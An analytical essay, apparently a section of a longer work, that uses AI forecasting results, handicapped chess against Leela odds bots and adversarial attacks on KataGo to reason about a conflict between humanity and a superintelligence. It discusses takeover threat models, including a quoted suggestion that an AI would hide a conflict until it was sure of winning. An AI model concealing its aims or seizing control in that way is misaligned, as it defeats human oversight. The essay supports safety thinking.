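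An agent that corrects its course still needs at least short-term forecasts, so it matters how much better than humans an AI could become at predicting human affairs. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists sceptical of near-term superintelligence, predicted that AI would not surpass humans at forecasting as it has at chess. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), they say that forecasting has a high "irreducible error", which comes from chance in the events themselves, and that human performance is already close to the limit. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. A coin toss is the extreme case, because no forecaster can do better than giving each side a 50% chance.

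Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has tested this since 2024. It asks a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of AI bots the same questions, such as what petrol will cost in America next month, and combines each team's answers. On a yes-or-no question that turns out yes, the bots score 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability), where ln is the natural logarithm. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column below converts each average score into the probability that the bots would have assigned to the correct answer if the professionals had assigned it 70%.

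| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The professionals' lead had nearly disappeared by spring 2026. The 95% confidence interval for the bots' score that season ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the 99 shared questions could not show which team was better. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The professionals had three days for each question, while the bots answered in the last hour and a half. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that only four of them did by summer, and that the gap between the teams was well within the range of chance (p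 = 0.935).

In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Forecasters on Metaculus had earlier put the chance of a bot winning that cup at 15%. A Texan hobbyist built the winning bot in less than 150 hours. As Hindustan Times notes, the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, and the cup tests forecasts only four months ahead. The forecaster Robert de Neufville had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says he now thinks they are close, though he also works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters.

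Researchers disagree more about ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. But it last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment, a company that provides human superforecasts to clients, criticized the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It said the 2024 forecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although teams do better than individuals. It also suspected that the leading systems might be copying prediction markets, since an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market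 prices it was shown.

These complaints are reasonable, although Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer. It also cited the large lead that professionals had held in Metaculus's contests. That evidence is weaker now, because the lead shrank even though the professionals could discuss each question with one another and made fresh forecasts every season.

The best AI forecasters are roughly level with the best humans, whereas the rating formula gives Carlsen about one point in a hundred games against Stockfish. The forecasting results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction but don't confirm it, because AI systems have only just reached the level at which the supposed ceiling would begin to matter. Chess engines also spent several years around the world champion's level before they surpassed it. Astral Codex Ten's July post calls the prediction a great test case and says we should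 have a good idea of the answer within a year. So far, the improvement from spring to summer 2026 is too small to show whether AI forecasters have reached a ceiling or only paused.

Even a forecaster with a small edge can gain a lot by using it often enough. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, which is nearly sixteen doublings. AI systems can bet on hundreds of markets a week, while a person might spend hours finding and pricing one good bet. In the toy model, this corresponds to a large n. The return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, and results like this become known partly because they are exceptional. The developer told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't do it again, because his AI had taken most of the easy money and people with similar AIs were competing for the rest. His edge shrank as he used it, whereas the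 model keeps m constant.

Most tournament questions are about what will happen, but planning a conflict would also require forecasting what would happen after each possible action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) says that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. It adds that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found them significantly worse on conditional questions like these, and that the experts consulted for the post thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on them. Humans and machines have both done badly at forecasting AI itself. In summer 2026, top forecasters of both kinds gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (a famous open problem in mathematics) that year, and the post lists this among their failures. A first conflict with a superintelligence would be at least as unfamiliar to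 forecasters.

Conditional forecasts are hard to score in real life because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. The institute's researchers are therefore using Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on, repeating this as often as they like. They then measure how much the decision changed the outcome and compare the result with the AI's forecast.

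## What happens when the engine starts with fewer pieces

Both players in a normal chess game start with the same pieces, so Stockfish beats an amateur through skill alone. In a conflict with a superintelligence, however, humanity would start with nearly all the land, factories, weapons and power stations. Chess players have long made lopsided pairings interesting by playing odds games, in which the stronger side starts with one or more pieces missing. These games measure how big a disadvantage skill can overcome. The results have changed a lot since 2023, because programmers have built engines that specialise in playing from behind.

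### An amateur with an extra piece

titotal ran the experiment in 2023. Their estimated chance against Stockfish 14 on equal terms was 1 in 1.3 million, so they went to the chess site Lichess, deleted some of Stockfish's pieces and played it at the site's top level. Players count material in points, with 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, which makes a full side worth 39.

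| Missing from Stockfish's side | Points | titotal's results |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 9 | 9 wins in 10 games |
| Two bishops | 6 | 2 wins in 4 games |
| Rook | 5 | first win after about 50 games |
| Knight | 3 | lost every game |

Under the rating formula, a 90% score implies a lead of about 380 points. The extra queen was therefore worth roughly 2,800 points to titotal, enough to close the 2,449-point gap and create that lead. The rook was worth about 1,800 points, which still left them winning only 2% of the time. Four games are too few to estimate the value of the two bishops.

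titotal's method was simple. They kept their pieces protected, avoided anything fancy and exchanged pieces at every opportunity. With an extra queen they had 39 points against 30, a lead of 30%. Once each side had lost its bishops and knights the count was 27 against 18, a lead of 50%, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with.

An extra rook proved far harder to win with than two extra bishops, which is odd because the usual count puts a rook only one point lower. titotal attributes this to the fact that a rook starts shut in the corner and is most useful late in the game. Until the rook came out, titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms, and by then Stockfish had usually won back most of the rook's value.

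Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who tunes the odds-playing bots of the Leela Chess Zero project, reached a similar view from far more games. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, he values a knight in the starting position at 3, a bishop at 3.5, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8. Two bishops are therefore worth 7 and a rook 4, which fits titotal's results much better. Humanity's resources would lose value in the same way if they took a long time to put to use, like a car factory that needs a year of refitting before it can make anything useful in a fight.

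### Engines trained on human mistakes

Stockfish's minimax search is not designed for playing an amateur with fewer pieces. When Stockfish is a queen down, every move loses against the best replies, so it picks the move that loses most slowly. That can easily be an exchange of pieces that makes the game easier for the human. titotal suspected that a grandmaster might do better than an engine here, because a person can set traps they know an amateur will fall into.

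The Leela team set out to build an engine that does this. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, and the team started with a setting called Contempt, which makes it play as if its opponent were weaker. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* reports that with this setting, the bot that started without its queen performed at about 1800 on Lichess's rapid scale, an ordinary club player's level.

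The second step was to train neural networks for odds games. In each training game, a Leela network played with a piece missing against a network trained to imitate human play, such as Maia, and the two never swapped colours. The odds network therefore learned strong play for the side with fewer pieces and human play, errors included, for the other. Kaufman says each network needed between 100,000 and 500,000 games. The team kept the number that low by starting from networks that already played extremely well.

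A third problem was that too much search made the bots play worse. Joshi (2025) explains in *Search-contempt* that Leela's odds play improved with more search up to a point, then began to resemble an ordinary engine's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trap wins 60% of the time if the human makes the natural reply and 5% if they find the refutation, and that players at this level find it one time in five. The trap is then worth 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 5%, or 49%. But a long enough search finds the refutation and values the trap at 5%, as if the human were certain to play it, so the engine prefers a dull move worth 10%.

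Joshi's fix is to stop the search from improving the human's play. At each of the opponent's turns, the program searches normally for a small number of visits and records how often it has tried each reply. It then freezes those proportions and keeps drawing replies from them, however bad some turn out to be. It still searches its own moves as deeply as it can. Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

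| Positions searched per move | Wins, ordinary search | Wins, frozen replies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Against people online, the change added about 150 rating points. But a program that underrates its opponent can allow a strong reply. Kolby McGowan, one of the developers, says that the bots now use part of their computation for ordinary search to prevent their own blunders, and that with enough searching they still refute their own tricks.

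### Matches against masters and grandmasters

The table below gives the main results against strong players. A time control of 3+2 means each player gets three minutes for the game plus two seconds per move. Bullet games give each player a minute or two, blitz around five minutes, rapid around fifteen, and classical an hour or more. In "queen for knight", the engine starts without its queen and the human without one knight.

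| Date | Human side | Handicap | Time control | Score (engine–human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | Blitz and rapid | 3–7 |
| Autumn 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15+10 | 15–3 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | Blitz and rapid | 9.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60+30 | 3.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3+2 | 8.5–0.5 |
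| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3+2 | 14–2 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Queen | Bullet | Drawn |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3+2 | 9.5–4.5 |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90+30 | 22–9 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen for knight | 3+1 | 14–20 |

The first and third rows come close to a controlled comparison, because Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings and both played at knight odds. Navara faced ordinary Leela with the Contempt setting, while Liang faced a network trained for odds. Sadler's *GM David Navara* (2024) describes the Contempt setting as the innovation that led to the Navara match. Leela's score in the 3+2 games rose from 1.5 out of 6 against Navara to 8 out of 10 against Liang, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). That is an improvement of about 430 points in nine months by the rating formula,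 although sixteen games leave a wide margin of error.

The Lenderman match was unofficial, but the score was far better than engines had achieved before. According to *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024), the previous best result came from three matches in which the engine Komodo Dragon played grandmasters at the same handicap and speed, winning 3 games, drawing 8 and losing 10.

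Benjamin, a former US champion who had advised IBM on Deep Blue in 1997, played the first knight-odds exhibition at a classical time control. VnExpress, a Vietnamese newspaper, reports that he won the first two games by reaching closed positions with symmetrical pawns, which engines have traditionally handled badly. He miscalculated in the fifth game and lost, then played safe and drew the last three, twice settling for a repetition when he was ahead in material. Kaufman (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, called the last draw a miracle for Leela, which was losing the endgame. He adds that the team raised Leela's search limit by half after the first day and that Leela outscored Benjamin from then on, though he says this might be coincidence.

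The Jerusalem event is the best evidence on rook odds. Prize money made the players take the games seriously, and sitting together at a chess club ruled out secret help from another engine. Leela moved at blitz speed on a home computer playing up to twelve games at once. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 of its 31 games at rook odds. The players' average rating was 2166, so Leela's performance rating (the rating that would explain its results in these games) was 2321. That is above the 2300 needed for the title of FIDE Master, two steps below grandmaster. The true figure may be higher, because twelve of the seventeen players were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players often improve faster than their ratings.

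Nobody in Jerusalem won with the extra rook unless Lichess rated their play at least 97% accurate. Some players lost at 90 to 92%, and they rarely made an obvious blunder. Leela kept the position complicated and reduced its deficit a little at a time until one serious mistake by the player made the game close. It then usually won through the player's further small errors.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (March 2026) described a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to finish ahead of the bot over 30 consecutive blitz games at queen-for-knight odds. Several grandmasters and nine International Masters failed. Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, had a losing record on his first day but eventually won 20–14. The bot had no network for this handicap, so it used one trained for rook odds.

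### What an extra piece is worth

Humans do much better against the bot when they have more time to think. Caruana, then ranked second in the world, scored half a point out of nine at 3+2. In the same week Benjamin, aged 60 and rated 2473, won his match against the same bot with an hour on his clock. Liang scored 2 out of 10 at 3+2 but won the slower part of his match 2.5–1.5. Leela Chess Zero found that, in rook-odds games, the bot performed at about 2900 at 3+2 against top grandmasters but at 2321 at 90+30.

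Even one extra second per move helps the human player. During the queen-for-knight challenge, Leela scored over 86% in its first 300 games at three minutes with no added time. When the organisers added one second per move, its performance rating fell by more than a hundred points. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so the change added over 70 seconds to a clock of 180. The organisers opened their next challenge, at two-knight odds, on 21 March 2026 without the added second, because the International Master Kacper Drozdowski had just beaten the bot convincingly with it at that handicap.

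Only the human used the extra time, though. Leela stopped searching at a fixed limit and usually moved within a second or two, whatever the time control. The matches therefore show how much people gain from thinking longer when the machine does not. Joshi's results suggest that a bot with frozen replies would also have benefited from more search, and a superintelligence would presumably keep thinking while its opponents deliberated.

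Stronger players also get more out of the same extra piece. In a comment that titotal quotes, Kaufman estimates that a knight is worth around a thousand rating points to a player of about International Master level. He rates himself at about 2400 and breaks even at knight odds against students of about 1800, so the knight is worth 600 there. He thinks a 1400 player could give a knight to an 1100 player, which makes it worth 300. Among typical eight-year-olds, he thinks it is worth perhaps 50. Children lose pieces so often that starting with an extra one hardly matters. titotal's father, a strong player, used to beat them at queen odds when they were a child, but Stockfish won only one in ten such games against them as an adult.

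The Jerusalem games look like an exception. Leela's performance rating was higher against titled players (2417) than against the whole field, as if the extra rook had helped the better players less. The Leela Chess Zero project attributes this to draws. The bot will accept a draw by early repetition when the opening has gone badly for it. Weaker players take the draw, while stronger ones play on for a win and sometimes lose.

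Exchanging pieces protects a lead for the reason titotal found. Kaufman (2025) argues in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4, whoever the opponent is. The odds bots therefore avoid even exchanges, which visibly frustrated Nakamura. In all five human wins at rook odds in Jerusalem, the human exchanged pieces to reach a winning endgame. In the earlier toy model, skill needs many decisions to overcome a head start, and exchanging pieces leaves fewer decisions to make.

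Trading pieces can work for a beginner too. One commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of online games, had played perhaps fifteen normal games of chess. With Leela starting without its bishops and knights, they won on about the tenth try by trading off the remaining pieces. Once Leela was down to a king and a rook, it had so few possible moves that the commenter could check each one for danger before replying.

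### Reading the online record

By December 2025 the Leela bots had played more than a million games, nearly 700,000 of them at queen odds. The sample is large but not random. The analysis of online games suggests that people who start winning consistently get bored and stop, or move to a harder handicap, while people who keep losing stay interested and keep playing. Blass (2024), in *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev*, found one player who had lost 216 games at knight odds, drawn 4 and won 1. In the online-games analysis, a single user with more than a thousand games produced a visible spike in one of the graphs.

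Players also tend to match Leela's speed, so they make worse moves than they would against a person. Some resign early because the games are unrated and they can always have a rematch. All of this inflates the bots' results, and the analyst tends to win a little more often than would be expected from the data.

Other effects favour the humans. Xiong said his many bullet games against the queen-odds bot had helped him win the prize, and another strong player played about 70 games, until he had scored more than half. The prize went to the first player to finish ahead, so the 20–14 in the table is the best result from a group of strong players, most of whom lost heavily. Kaufman runs the bots himself and reports many of the results, although anyone can look up the games on Lichess.

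The prearranged matches avoid some of these problems but are short. Benjamin would have lost his match by the same margin if he had lost one of the games he won. The broad pattern is reliable because it recurs across many players and handicaps, but the exact break-even points are uncertain.

### The dispute over material and skill

titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared humanity fighting a very capable AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. Miles thought the details hardly mattered, because you cannot expect to beat a superior opponent. titotal replied that an amateur can beat Stockfish, and that "All I need is an extra queen." If skill always found a way, it would be equally obvious that Stockfish should beat titotal at queen odds, and it doesn't.

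titotal thinks that a rogue AI discovered early could face all the world's militaries while still depending on people for electricity and servers. A less intelligent AI that people could control might also defeat a more intelligent one if it had much more to work with. A commenter on the post answered that a superintelligence would not let anyone discover the fight until it was sure of winning. That reply concedes titotal's main point, since it accepts that the AI would lose if it had to fight too soon.

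Erik Hoel argues in The Intrinsic Perspective that people overrate intelligence because they picture contests in which everything else is equal. He says a superintelligence with only its king and pawns would lose even to a casual chess player like him, who would simply trade down. He also expects that great human StarCraft players would consistently beat a superintelligence that had to start 30 seconds late. He calls such positions no-win scenarios, in which no path to victory exists, however intelligent the player.

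Hoel is surely right about the king and pawns. The engine has eight points of material against the human's 39, and if the human gives up a piece for the last few pawns, the engine has nothing left to win with. The StarCraft claim deserves less confidence because it is a guess about a game nobody has played, and strong players have made similar guesses about chess and been wrong.

One such guess appears in *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. It rates AlphaZero at about 3500 and values a pawn at about 200 rating points, so AlphaZero without its queen would play at about 1500. A grandmaster rated 2500 should then "reliably crush" it, and the essay concludes that even superintelligence cannot overcome a disadvantage of that size. The estimate may well be right for AlphaZero, which had no training in odds games. But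 by January 2025, Leela's queen-odds bot had won 338 one-minute games, drawn 50 and lost 58 against players rated over 3000 in Lichess bullet. The essay's prediction holds up better in slower games. Kaufman, now 78, says he generally loses to the bot at blitz and generally wins at rapid.

Experts made the same kind of mistake about smaller handicaps. After Nakamura lost at knight odds, Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, expected rook odds at the same speed to be fairly competitive. Nakamura also expected the larger handicap to help him more than it did, and he lost 9.5–4.5. According to the Leela Chess Zero project, it seemed obvious for decades that a master with an extra rook could beat an engine in classical chess.

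The analyst of the online games thinks many people have a strong intuition that structural advantages beat intelligence in a conflict, and recommends playing Leela to complicate that intuition. A friend of the analyst's understood AI risk better after they discussed the bot. This seems a fair use of the evidence, because people who have never watched a grandmaster with an extra knight lose to an engine are likely to underestimate what skill can do with inferior forces, and seeing such games corrects that error.

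The results of odds games don't show that engines will eventually overcome every handicap. In *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat top humans?*, a forum debate from October 2025, Uri Blass guessed that the limit against the very best players in classical chess lies between two pawns and a knight. Another member said that with anything more than a knight missing, the computer is "toast no matter how strong it is". The Jerusalem event a month later doesn't contradict either claim, because its players were well below the world's best. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in classical games its bots would break even with a 2600 player at knight odds and a 2400 player at rook odds, so a player of Caruana's class would be favored at both.

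Whether a handicap is beyond recovery depends on whether the opponent makes few enough errors to keep the lead, and part of the disagreement comes from considering only the board. An engine that is a knight down probably loses to perfect play, however well it plays, but it beats grandmasters at blitz because they make mistakes. One member of the same forum guessed that a top engine with only a king and pawns would need very few games to beat an opponent that had a full set of pieces but moved at random.

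The outcome of a conflict with a superintelligence would then depend on how well humanity used its lead. Hoel and titotal picture people who know they are ahead and can use the advantage, like an adult with an extra queen, though titotal accepts that the weaker side needs to know enough about the game to use its resources. Yudkowsky's example of an air conditioner sent to the eleventh century suggests people who do not understand what is happening to them, more like the eight-year-olds for whom an extra knight is worth 50 points. Chess does not establish either picture, and most of the disagreement about the outcome is over which one is closer to the truth.

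### Why there is no fixed exchange rate

It would be convenient to take a number from these games, such as how much material equals how much skill, and apply it to humanity and an AI. But even within chess the number varies enormously:

| Source of the estimate | Rating points per point of material |
|---|---|
| titotal with an extra queen against Stockfish | about 310 |
| Kaufman, knight odds near International Master level | about 330 |
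| Kaufman, knight odds among eight-year-olds | about 17 |
| The Effective Altruism Forum essay, for AlphaZero | about 200 |
| Leela's piece-odds bot, from one handicap to the next | about 70 |

The last figure, from Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), isn't strictly comparable with the others because it measures the effect of a further piece when the bot is already behind. The rate depends on how many pieces are already missing, who has the extra material, how long they have to think and what the engine learned in training.

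Outside chess, there is no agreed unit for measuring a handicap. titotal says that the equivalent of an extra queen would have to be far more than 30% more people, because generals have often won when badly outnumbered. But an AI confined to one company's servers might face a disadvantage of thousands to one, far greater than in any odds game. Each side's resources are also harder to count because some of them, unlike chess pieces, can change sides.

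The comparison is harder still because the bots learned to play well from behind by practising the exact contest, from the exact starting position, hundreds of thousands of times. An AI could not rehearse a war with humanity that way, though it could practise parts of one, such as persuading people or breaking into computers, and it would have far more material on human behaviour than Maia had. The bots also work from a model of the average human player. According to the analysis of the online games, a future version could study a particular opponent's past games and aim at that person's likely mistakes, which no odds bot has yet done.

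## Weaknesses that survive superhuman play

The Leela odds bots win by exploiting mistakes that people typically make. In Go, researchers trained a weak program to beat a superhuman engine by exploiting the engine's mistakes. A strong amateur then learned the program's method and used it to beat the engine without a computer's help.

### Average and worst-case strength

An Elo rating measures a player's average strength against the opponents they happened to face. Worst-case strength is how well the player does against the opponent best suited to beating them. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock will have a perfect record if their opponents have all played scissors, but will lose every game to an opponent who plays paper.

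Game theorists measure this weakness as exploitability. In a fair two-player game, it is the highest average score any opponent could get against a player, minus the half point per game the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. A rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 0.5, the maximum, while one who chooses among the three moves at random with equal probability has an exploitability of zero.

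*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) calculates exploitability exactly for the games it studies, because tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle programs. Nobody can do that for Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions. Researchers instead look for an opponent that does well against the engine, and use that opponent's score as a lower bound on the engine's exploitability.

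### The attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go engine. KataGo learned through self-play, and they estimate that it is stronger than any human once it searches more than about 128 positions per move. The attacker could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not see its weights. The network was not updated during the attack, so KataGo could not learn from its losses.

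The attacking program started out playing at random. It trained on games against KataGo, learning only from its own side's moves, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies when it looked ahead. It would have learned slowly if it lost every game, so the team started it against an early, weak version of KataGo that did no searching. Whenever the attacker was winning often enough, they gave it a stronger opponent, ending with the best network searching 131,072 positions per move.

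A Go game ends when both players pass. The first attacker the researchers trained won by getting KataGo to pass while stray enemy stones still stood in its territory. Human players would agree that those stones were dead and remove them, but under the computer rules in use, the stones made KataGo lose the territory and the game. The result depends on the scoring rules, but KataGo had trained under these rules and the researchers had set it to use them. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but the trick stopped working once KataGo searched 32 positions per move. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost every game.

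The researchers then trained a new attacker against the patched KataGo, and it exposed a more serious error. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside while KataGo plays elsewhere. A person who had played for only a few months might see the danger, but KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the whole ring. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that engines like his misjudge groups that loop back on themselves because such groups rarely occur in normal games.

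This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move. It won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. Wang and colleagues also let KataGo search a billion positions from each of five board positions where it had made a mistake, and it still chose a losing move every time.

The attacker trained on about a million games, under 2% of the number KataGo had trained on. Wang and colleagues estimated that its training took 14% as much computation as KataGo's. A later paper by some of the same researchers revised this to 10%.

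In ordinary play the attacker is very weak. Tony Wang, the first author and a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. He also beat the passing attacker twice, by more than 250 points each time, according to *Human games*, the project's page of game records.

Ratings cannot describe this pattern. A 97.3% score implies that the attacker is about 620 points stronger than KataGo, which at this setting is more than 1,200 points above the best human rating on record. But when the team put the attacker on KGS, an online Go server, it ranked at around 17 kyu, a novice's level. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats every professional, and a novice beats the attacker. This breaks Tessa's rule in Yudkowsky's story, that a player who beats the second-best will also beat the third-best. The rule still works when all the players are trying to play good Go, but the attacker was trained to beat a single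 opponent.

### Winning by hand

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, learned to use the ring attack himself by studying the attacker's games. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* called it a rare human win since AlphaGo's victory in 2016. Go players were sharing the news by 18 February 2023, when the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* (2023) began.

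Pelrine had no computer help during these games, but he did not find the flaw himself. KataGo had been public since 2019 and professionals used it daily for practice and analysis, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited the flaw before their program did.

He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, which are free moves at the start of the game. A human professional with that head start would win almost every game against any human or machine. In the chess odds games, a lead was worth less to players who made more mistakes, and here a superhuman engine lost despite an enormous lead because it could not detect the threat.

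The method worked on other engines too. Pelrine beat Leela Zero, a separate Go program, and other people used ring attacks against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The attacking program did much worse against unfamiliar engines, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It was still predicting KataGo's replies, and these engines often made moves it did not predict. Pelrine could adapt the attack because he understood why it worked.

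### Three attempts at a defence

Wu responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions where a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo searching just 32 positions per move. But Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new version, and the retrained attacker won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

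Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* For the second, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained a new attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new engine on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the flaw came from KataGo's design. The new engine played at the level of top professionals.

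The last column of the table gives the attacker's total training compute as a share of its opponent's.

| Opponent | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Same | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more positions | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
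| Same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Same | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The 467% figure is misleading because the transformer had little training and its attacker was adapted from the original attacker. That adaptation took less computing power than training the transformer did.

All three defences failed, though the first two made attacks harder. A fresh attacker, trained without seeing any of the nine rounds, won 81% of its games against the final KataGo at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power. In their arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. Defence is still difficult because it has to work against attacks nobody has found yet.

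Nearly all the successful attacks used some kind of ring. The variations look minor to a person and are equally easy to stop, but an engine that had learned to handle one shape still misjudged the next. The only really new attack was the "gift" attack, in which KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones to set up a recapture that the rule against repeating a position then blocked. This attack beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91% of games when that version searched 512 positions per move.

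*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post written before these tests, described two possibilities. KataGo might have nearly the right concepts, with one or two bugs that more training could remove, or so many errors that a new attacker would always find another. The results fall between the two. More than a year of training on ring positions did not remove the ring problem, but the attackers did not find an endless variety of unrelated errors either.

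*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that combines a transformer with KataGo's usual design. Tseng and colleagues describe this network as more robust but still vulnerable, and suggest training engines against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of themselves. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports some support for this suggestion from a fighting game, where researchers froze their best agents and trained an attacker against each one. Agents trained with two-player methods, including ones that use a population of opponents, were mostly harder to exploit than an agent trained in single-player mode. But human testers could still beat them fairly consistently by staying on the defensive and timing low kicks.

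### Fortresses in chess

Stockfish's best-known weakness is misjudging fortresses, positions in which the side with more material cannot break through. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives an example in which White's extra rooks can do nothing useful while Black safely moves the king back and forth. Beginners can see that the position is a draw, but Stockfish rates White as winning until its search gets close to the fifty-move rule, which allows a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move.

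Stockfish misjudged a fortress in a game against Leela Chess Zero in April 2025. Playing White, it evaluated its position as almost certainly won. On move 47 Leela gave up its queen to set up the fortress. According to The Spectator, humans could readily see that Stockfish's queen and rooks had no way in, but Stockfish missed this. It moved them around for more than thirty moves and then sacrificed a rook, but the fortress held. The *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* post says Leela does no better than Stockfish on fortresses. Leela did do better in this game, although Stockfish won the match.

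A commenter on the post explained that the problem remains because Stockfish's developers test every change in a long series of self-play games, and detecting fortresses has not added enough strength to justify the extra code. The commenter thought it would be easy to build a slightly weaker Stockfish without the flaw. Because the tests measure average results, they give developers little reason to fix a rare error, even one that looks obvious to a person.

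The post uses fortresses to argue that Stockfish can beat every human without understanding every position better than humans do. Similarly, an AI could have gaps that a child would notice and still win a fight for control of the future. This is a good reply to the claim that a single silly mistake proves an AI is harmless.

But the argument depends on the kind of weakness. Stockfish usually loses half a point when it misjudges a fortress, and an amateur will almost always have lost long before reaching one. The ring error turns a won game into a lost one, and the weaker side can cause it deliberately. KataGo also beat everyone for three years while it had this flaw. Its record didn't reveal the flaw because nobody had yet played the moves that exploit it.

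A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the later Go tests, suggested that the two weaknesses may be related. The commenter thought some of the newer attacks work by delaying the collapse until it is too many moves away for the network to detect. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the attacker's winning traps closed about 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape, compared with 6.4 moves against a much shallower search.

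### What humanity would need

A hidden flaw in the stronger player matters most when the ordinary gap in strength is huge. The rating formula gives titotal a 1 in 1.3 million chance of beating Stockfish. If there were a 1% chance that titotal knew a trick that won 90% of the time, their overall chance would be about 0.9%, nearly 12,000 times higher. Humanity's chances in a conflict with a superintelligence might likewise depend less on the size of the gap than on whether people had found a usable flaw.

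Wang and colleagues found a weakness in KataGo because they had a frozen copy of it, a million games to practise in and another program to do the searching. People would most likely meet these conditions before a conflict began. A company that trains an AI can freeze copies of it and test them repeatedly. It can also read the copies' internal numbers, which the Go attacker could not do with KataGo's.

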